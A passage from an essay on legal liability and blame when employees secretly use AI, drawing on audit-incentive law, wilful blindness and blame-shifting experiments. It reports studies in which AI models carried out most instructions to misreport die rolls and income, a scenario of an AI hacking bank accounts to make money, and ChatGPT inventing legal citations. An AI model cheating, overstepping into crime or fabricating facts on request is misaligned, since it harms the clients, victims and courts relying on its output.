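The law could reduce liability for firms that audit and report what they find. If their liability fell to a fifth, the consulting firm would expect to pay £120,000 instead of £200,000, so it would audit after delivery as long as the audits cost less than £80,000. The US federal sentencing guidelines for organisations have done something similar since 1991, reducing penalties for companies that meet certain compliance duties.

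The obvious objection is that the clients pay for the discount. In the example, six clients discover errors that cost them £600,000, but they recover only £120,000. The firm also has less reason to avoid risky work, because it bears only about an eighth of the remaining £1 million of harm. One reply is to reduce only the fines, but that does little for a firm that worries mainly about compensation.

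Arlen and Kraakman prefer to keep liability high for firms that cooperate and make it higher still for those that don't. A firm that does everything required of it would still pay the harm divided by the probability of detection, which here is about £167,000 for each of the six discovered errors, or £1 million in total. A firm that didn't audit would have only two discovered errors, so auditing would be cheaper only if the firm had to pay more than £500,000 for each. A regulator could impose such sums more easily than a court deciding what one bakery lost, but some firms couldn't pay them.

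Another way to protect firms that audit themselves is to keep the audits out of court. By the end of 1996, at least 18 American states had given environmental audits some form of legal privilege. Arlen and Kraakman object that a privilege also shields the employees who did wrong, and that firms would be foolish to expect officials to ignore what they know. For the bakery, a privilege could hide the best evidence that its report was wrong. Some states addressed part of this objection by protecting only firms that disclosed and corrected the violations they found.

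A separate duty to supervise penalises the firm for failing to check, whatever an audit would have found. Supervising lawyers already have such a duty under their professional rules. If the consulting firm's audits cost £50,000, an extra penalty of more than £225,000 for each error discovered in an unaudited year would make auditing cheaper than not auditing. The duty also makes the threat of audits believable, because analysts can see that the firm would lose money by skipping them.

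It is hard for a court to decide how much supervision is enough, and a firm may buy an impressive programme that finds nothing. According to *Organizational Misconduct*, American courts and agencies typically ask whether an organisation had internal structures "ostensibly designed" to detect and discourage wrongdoing. The standard can also be very low. *Corporate Incentives to Care* (DeMott, 1997) quotes the *Caremark* test, under which company directors are liable only for a lack of good faith, as when they show a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight.

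Arlen and Kraakman reply that even a badly defined duty produces some monitoring, whereas strict liability may produce none. They would also keep vicarious liability alongside the duty, so a sham programme would at most save the firm the extra penalty. A court can make it harder to fake a programme by asking how many reports the auditors opened and what they changed.

A third approach treats wilful ignorance as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a company had copied a deep fryer and then hired a lawyer to search for patents, but didn't tell the lawyer about the copying. The US Supreme Court held that a person is wilfully blind if they believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately avoid learning it. The English idea of blind-eye knowledge is similar. A partner might meet this test if an analyst's output doubled overnight and the partner suspected the analyst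 was using a chatbot but told colleagues not to ask about it.

The wilful blindness rule doesn't cover a partner who never suspects anything, so it may favour incurious partners over attentive ones. Knowing from surveys that many office workers hide AI use is also different from believing that AI wrote a particular report. But an incurious partner can still be negligent, and a negligence claim doesn't require proof of what the partner suspected. The rule is most useful for claims such as fraud, where a partner would otherwise benefit from ignoring a specific warning. It gives the firm little reason to start auditing, because a firm that suspects nothing can't be wilfully blind.

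### Delegating the blame

Principals can also avoid blame by delegating, at least in the laboratory. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) put students in Zurich into groups of four to divide points worth three Swiss francs each. Player A could give everyone five points, or give nine each to A and B and one each to the other two. A could also leave the choice to B. One of the other two could then give up a point to deduct up to seven from the rest of the group.

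When A made the unfair choice, A lost 4.27 points on average. When A delegated and B made the same choice, A lost 1.31 and B lost 3.96. Players seem to have expected this, because 56% of A players delegated when punishment was possible, compared with 17% when it wasn't. Delegating was also the most profitable choice. When other students played ten rounds, the share who delegated rose from 53% in the first half to 66% in the second, and the players who could punish did not become harsher towards those who delegated.

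In another version, A could delegate to a computerised die that gave an unfair result 40% of the time. When the result was unfair, As who had used the die lost 2.98 points, compared with 4.64 when they chose the unfair result themselves. Delegating to the die therefore removed about a third of the punishment, while delegating to a person removed over two thirds. A chatbot isn't a die, but people can't punish either. If the comparison holds, a firm that wants to avoid blame gains more from having an analyst between itself and the chatbot than from using the chatbot directly.

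*Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (Oexl and Grossman, 2013) found that decision makers escaped punishment by delegating even when the intermediary could only choose between two unfair outcomes. An analyst whose deadline leaves no time for checking is in a similar position. But in Garofalo and Rott's *Shifting blame*, when a spokesperson announced an unfair decision, recipients punished both the decision maker and the spokesperson more, partly because of how the spokespersons delivered the news.

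The players in Zurich knew exactly who had decided what, but a client rarely does. Also, the bakery's contract is with the firm, so the firm pays even if the bakery is angrier with the analyst. Shifting blame probably protects the partner's reputation more than it protects the firm's money.

### Asking for dishonesty without saying so

Vague instructions also make it easier to ask for dishonest work. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), 597 Americans reported ten die rolls and earned one cent per spot reported, so they could earn more by lying. Of those who reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest. The others had to delegate the reporting to a simple program, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it.

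| How participants instructed the program | Share who asked for honest reports |
|---|---|
| Wrote a rule for each number | About 75% |
| Chose example data for it to learn from | About 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

A second experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, gave almost the same results. Writing "if the die shows 1, report 6" requires a person to spell out the lie, which they can avoid by turning a dial towards profit. A manager who tells an analyst only to double the number of reports may be doing something similar, although the dial controlled a program, not an employee. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding systems that make it easy for principals to claim they didn't know how a machine would interpret their instructions.

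They also had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for both human and AI agents. In the die task, there was no clear evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. In a similar experiment on declaring income for tax, people wanted machines to declare slightly less of the income than humans (82.9% compared with 85.0%).

Human and AI agents differed much more in their obedience. Across the two tasks, humans carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money, while the AI models carried out about 60% to 95%. These were older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so current ones may behave differently. The most effective way to stop the models from cheating was to add an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions. An analyst may refuse when a partner asks them to make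 site C look busy, but that safeguard is lost if the analyst passes the request to a chatbot without thinking about it.

Secret delegation to AI is not always harmful. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, people who could delegate to a language model without the other side knowing did so about 41% of the time, and payoffs did not fall.

### Dividing blame between people and AI

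Nobody seems to have tested how people divide blame between a supervisor and a subordinate who secretly used AI, but several recent experiments have tested similar situations. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four studies in which about 1,800 people read about a two-member bank team that had mishandled loan applications. The team consisted of an employee and either an AI system or another employee. In one scenario the team had put the wrong file numbers on applications. Participants rated the employee's responsibility at 65 on a scale from 0 to 100 when the partner was an AI system and 54 when it was a human.

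People judged themselves in the same way. Participants who imagined being the employee in a discrimination case assigned themselves 48 points when their partner was an AI and 41 when it was a human. The researchers traced part of the effect to a belief that AI has less autonomy than a person. They did not preregister the studies, and the bank in the scenario had openly assigned the AI system.

In other experiments, participants shifted blame from people to AI. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* describes a legal decision in which AI played a small, moderate or large part. As the AI's part grew, the human's responsibility rating fell from 5.56 to 3.87 on a seven-point scale and the AI's rose from 1.99 to 4.76. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a user told an AI system to make money and it hacked bank accounts.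 Fifty participants gave the AI system 78 points of blame out of 100 and the user 45.

These results are compatible if people blame whoever seemed to be making the decisions. An analyst who asks a chatbot for one visitor count and pastes it into a report would then get most of the blame. The analyst might get less if a personal AI agent invented the count and emailed it to the bakery overnight. But the analyst's secrecy could easily change both judgements, and none of these experiments tested the effect of that secrecy.

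Courts can't assign any blame to the AI system, so the blame has to go to someone else. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 mock jurors to divide fault for accidents among the victim, the company that deployed the AI system, the person who used it and the system itself. About 36% of the jurors blamed the AI system in at least one case. The researchers then explained that the system could not legally be at fault and asked for a new division. One juror, who had given the AI 15%, raised the victim's share from 10% to 25% and the user's from 35% to 45%, and cut the company's from 40% to 30%.

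In 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI system, the victim or the user received a larger share of the blame. Some of this increase was arithmetic, because the human shares now had to add up to 100%. But in 26 of 95 cases, the victim's or user's share rose more than proportionally. If the same happened in the bakery's case, the bakery could lose part of its compensation because it had trusted the report. The consulting firm, as the analyst's employer, would normally bear the analyst's larger share.

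Managers may also blame AI for work they were supposed to check. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Adding AI to the Org Chart* describes an experiment in which managers reviewed documents they believed came from an AI tool, an AI employee or a human employee. HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* reports that the label made little difference to most managers. But about 23% worked for organisations that already listed AI agents on their organisation charts. Managers in this group caught about 16% fewer errors when the AI was called an employee, and they held themselves less accountable and the AI more accountable. At one manager's organisation, when something goes wrong, people ask why an agent called Kevin made a mistake.

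Managers checked most carefully when they thought a human had done the work. Disclosure may therefore not improve checking as some hope, since a partner who knows about the chatbot might read the report less closely than one who doesn't.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for cases in which the nearest human takes the blame for a system that person had little control over. In Elish's account, this protects the technology and the organisations behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the passengers by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish's examples include Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected when the speed sensors iced over, leaving pilots who rarely flew by hand at that altitude only minutes to work out what was happening.

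The idea fits the secretive analyst poorly. The pilots had not chosen their autopilot and had almost no time to react. The analyst chose the chatbot, and could have checked the count before sending the report and told the partner that a chatbot had been used. Blaming the analyst for those choices is not excessive.

It may still be unfair to blame only the analyst. Suppose the firm had halved the time allowed for each report, provided no approved AI tool, and asked no questions when every analyst met the new deadline. If it then dismisses the analyst and tells the bakery that a rogue employee was responsible, it also blames the analyst for its own decisions. The analyst's secrecy makes this easier, because the firm can say it was deceived too. Moral blame doesn't have to add up to 100%, as it did for the mock jurors, so the analyst can deserve full blame for hiding the chatbot and the firm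 full blame for making careful work impossible.

Elish's idea better fits a worker who didn't choose the AI. William Cranford, the junior lawyer in *Johnson v. Dunn*, signed motions to which a supervisor had added citations invented by ChatGPT, though Cranford could have looked them up. The idea fits even better when a bank requires a clerk to approve 300 AI loan decisions in an eight-hour day, which leaves 96 seconds for each. If some turn out to be discriminatory, the clerk's name is on the approvals.
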